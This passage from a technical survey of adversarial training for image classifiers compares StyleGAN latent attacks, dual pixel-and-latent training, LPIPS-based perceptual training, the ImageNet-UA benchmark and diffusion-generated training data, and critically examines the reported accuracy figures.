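On MNIST, the error rate on real digits rose from 0.5% to 1.8%. It is unclear whether the "after" figures come from a new search against the retrained classifiers. If the test images came from a search against the original classifiers, the attack was not adapted to the retrained ones.

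### Generated examples that raise clean accuracy

Training on Poursaeed and colleagues' own adversarial images had the opposite effect on clean accuracy. They used StyleGAN, a GAN whose generator has separate "style" variables for broad properties, such as viewpoint and colour, and "noise" variables for fine detail. Their attack changes these variables in small steps until the classifier mislabels the image, usually within ten steps. To exclude unrealistic images, they trained only on those that fooled the classifier within ten steps.

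After training on generated examples, accuracy on real images rose from 88.9% to 89.5% on LSUN, a set of scene and object photographs, and from 95.7% to 96.2% on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution face images. Accuracy on adversarial images rose from 0% to 78.4% on LSUN and 83.6% on CelebA-HQ. It started at 0% because the method keeps changing an image until the original classifier gets it wrong. A new attack on the retrained classifier might bring its accuracy close to zero again if it ran for enough steps.

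More accurate labels probably explain why these images did no harm. When people labelled 4,800 of the LSUN images, 99.2% of majority votes matched the intended label, compared with under 90% for Song and colleagues' digits. There was no such check on CelebA-HQ, where Poursaeed and colleagues noticed that the attack had made some women's faces more masculine and removed some men's beards.

The gains are too small to show that adversarial images in particular improve accuracy. The paper gives the original LSUN classifier's accuracy as 87.7% in one passage and 88.9% in another, a difference twice the size of the gain. Adding the same number of ordinary StyleGAN images might have helped as much.

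### Training on pixels and latent codes together

A classifier trained only on changes to latent codes is still vulnerable to small pixel changes. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) therefore trained on both. For each image, they ran one PGD attack on the pixels and another on the latent code, then minimised the sum of the two losses.

To give every image an exact code, they trained StyleGAN on photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories. They then replaced each photograph with the closest picture StyleGAN could make. The resulting dataset has 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images. The pixel attack could change each pixel by 4/255, and the latent attack could change each number in the code by 0.02. These are the accuracies of their ResNet-50 classifiers:

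| Training | Unaltered | PGD on pixels | PGD on the code | Fog | $\ell_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 0.03% | 1.70% |
| Pixels only | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% | 19.76% | 41.98% |
| Code only | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% | 22.39% | 5.92% |
| Both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% | 31.78% | 51.36% |

The figures for ordinary and pixel training match, to two decimal places, the ImageNet results given earlier from Xiao, Yang and colleagues' 2022 paper. Both sets probably come from the same experiment and so don't independently confirm each other.

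Compared with pixel training alone, dual training raised accuracy under the latent attack by 13 points and lowered it under the pixel attack by only one. It also raised accuracy by 12 points under the fog attack and 9 under the $\ell_2$ attack, neither of which was used in training. Accuracy under the pixel attack fell more when Lin and colleagues added the latent attack to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the classifier's output. It dropped from 46.06% to 42.57%, while accuracy under the latent attack rose from 8.92% to 26.82%.

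Dual training also gave the highest clean accuracy on the original photographs, at 74.72%, compared with 71.08% for pixel training and 67.21% for ordinary training. The ordinary network is a poor baseline here because it was also trained on StyleGAN's copies. A network trained on the photographs would probably have done better.

The latent attack still fooled the dual-trained classifier on almost four in five images, although the classifier had trained against that kind of attack on the same generator. Lin and colleagues did not test a different generator or one that retrains against the classifier, so their results do not resolve the problem from the 30-round experiment.

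### Perceptual distance and unseen attacks

Defenders can also replace the pixel budget with a measure closer to human vision. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used the neural-network distance LPIPS, written $d$ here, in the min-max objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{d(x',\,x) \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x', y) \Big]$$

Warping, recolouring and adding noise can be equally noticeable but differ greatly in pixel distance. A pixel-distance limit large enough to cover all three would therefore allow far too much noise. The LPIPS distances of these changes are much more alike, so one LPIPS limit can cover them all.

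Laidlaw and colleagues tested classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes with $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, warping, recolouring and JPEG-based attacks. Perceptual training used none of these five. The "all five" column counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly under every one:

| Training | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ attack | All five | Strongest perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
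| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 75.3% | 46.1% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training made the classifier much more resistant to the five unseen attacks but lowered its clean accuracy by 16.5 points. An attack designed for the LPIPS budget itself still reduced its accuracy to 2.4%. On CIFAR-10, the most resistant classifier was only 71.6% accurate on clean images, and the same attack reduced its accuracy to 9.8%. Training used a faster, less thorough version of this attack, which may partly explain the low accuracy under the full version.

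How well LPIPS matches human vision depends on whether the comparison is between whole attacks or between individual images. Across attacks, Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between average LPIPS distance and how often people noticed a difference. *SCOOTER* ranked individual images within each attack and found that no automatic score agreed closely with people.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a broader test, ImageNet-UA. Each of its eight attacks applies a distortion, such as snow, wood grain or warping, and uses PGD to adjust the distortion's settings to fool the classifier. A classifier's score is its average accuracy under the eight attacks. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 1.6%, one adversarially trained on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255 scored 10.0%, and one trained on $\ell_2$ perturbations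 scored 13.9%.

DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on unlabelled images without adversarial training, had the highest benchmark score, 27.7%. Its accuracy was only 15.3% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 4/255. An adversarially trained transformer had 57.1% accuracy under that attack but a slightly lower benchmark score, 25.8%. Better general image recognition can therefore help against unfamiliar distortions about as much as training against small perturbations does.

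On a 100-class version of the benchmark, perceptual training scored 26.2%, and the best classifier trained on an $\ell_p$ budget scored 22.6%. This 3.6-point lead is much smaller than the 20 points in Laidlaw and colleagues' test, partly because a classifier can raise its average by resisting only some of the attacks. The paper also reports that a method for training against several norms raised the CIFAR-10 score from 21.4% to 51.1%. That gain is doubtful because the paper's tables list 45.8% for ordinary $\ell_2$ adversarial training.

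None of this measures resistance to images generated from noise. The LPIPS budget needs an original image, and Kaufmann and colleagues left out attacks based on generative models because they are often unstable and hard to limit to a fixed size.

### Ordinary synthetic images

The leading CIFAR-10 models also train on generated images, but these are ordinary samples from diffusion models that are not optimised to fool the classifier. Training on them raises robust accuracy under the usual limit on pixel changes.

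Generated images may also help somewhat against unseen distortions. On the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues report a score of 41.5% for an $\ell_\infty$-trained network and 51.5% for one trained on 50 million diffusion images. Clean accuracy also rose, from 86.1% to 92.4%. The training budget was 8/255 without the generated images and 4/255 with them. In another of their comparisons, halving the budget lowered the score from 41.4% to 37.3%, so the smaller budget is unlikely to explain the gain.

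### The cost of keeping up with the attacker

Dual training with five-step attacks needs 12 gradients per image, compared with six for pixel training alone. Half of the 12 involve the latent attack, which also has to run through StyleGAN. Perceptual training needs less computation. On CIFAR-10, it took a quarter as long as training against several attacks at once.

Training against guided diffusion would take far more computation. Huang and Tang's attack uses the target's gradient at every denoising step, so its images become outdated as training changes the classifier. NatADiff takes 103 seconds per image, so generating the 80,000 images for a single round would take 95 days on one graphics card.

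Purification defends a classifier without retraining it. A diffusion model cleans each incoming image, usually by adding noise and then removing it. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) is one example. Purification could remove the fine perturbations that plain classifier guidance tends to add, but it has less to remove when the error comes from the shape of a digit or the arrangement of a scene, because those survive the cleaning. A fair test would let the attacker optimise against the purifier and the classifier together.

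### Wrong labels in the training set

A generated image that no longer shows its intended class does more harm in training than in an attack. Suppose people agree with the intended label on 80% of the images in one of Dunn and colleagues' rounds, the same share as in their attack on the certified network. Then 16,000 of the 80,000 new training images have wrong labels. A classifier that learns to give nearly all 80,000 images their intended labels must learn to call some pictures of a 1 a "7". Its measured accuracy on the generator's images then rises partly because it has learned these wrong labels.

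Stronger attacks make this more likely. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* describes how optimisation can raise an attack's success by lowering image quality. Keeping only images that fool the classifier after a few small steps, as Poursaeed and colleagues did, reduces the problem but also excludes larger changes that an attacker might use. Checking the labels by hand is slow, since one round would need 400,000 judgements with the five workers per image that Song and colleagues used.
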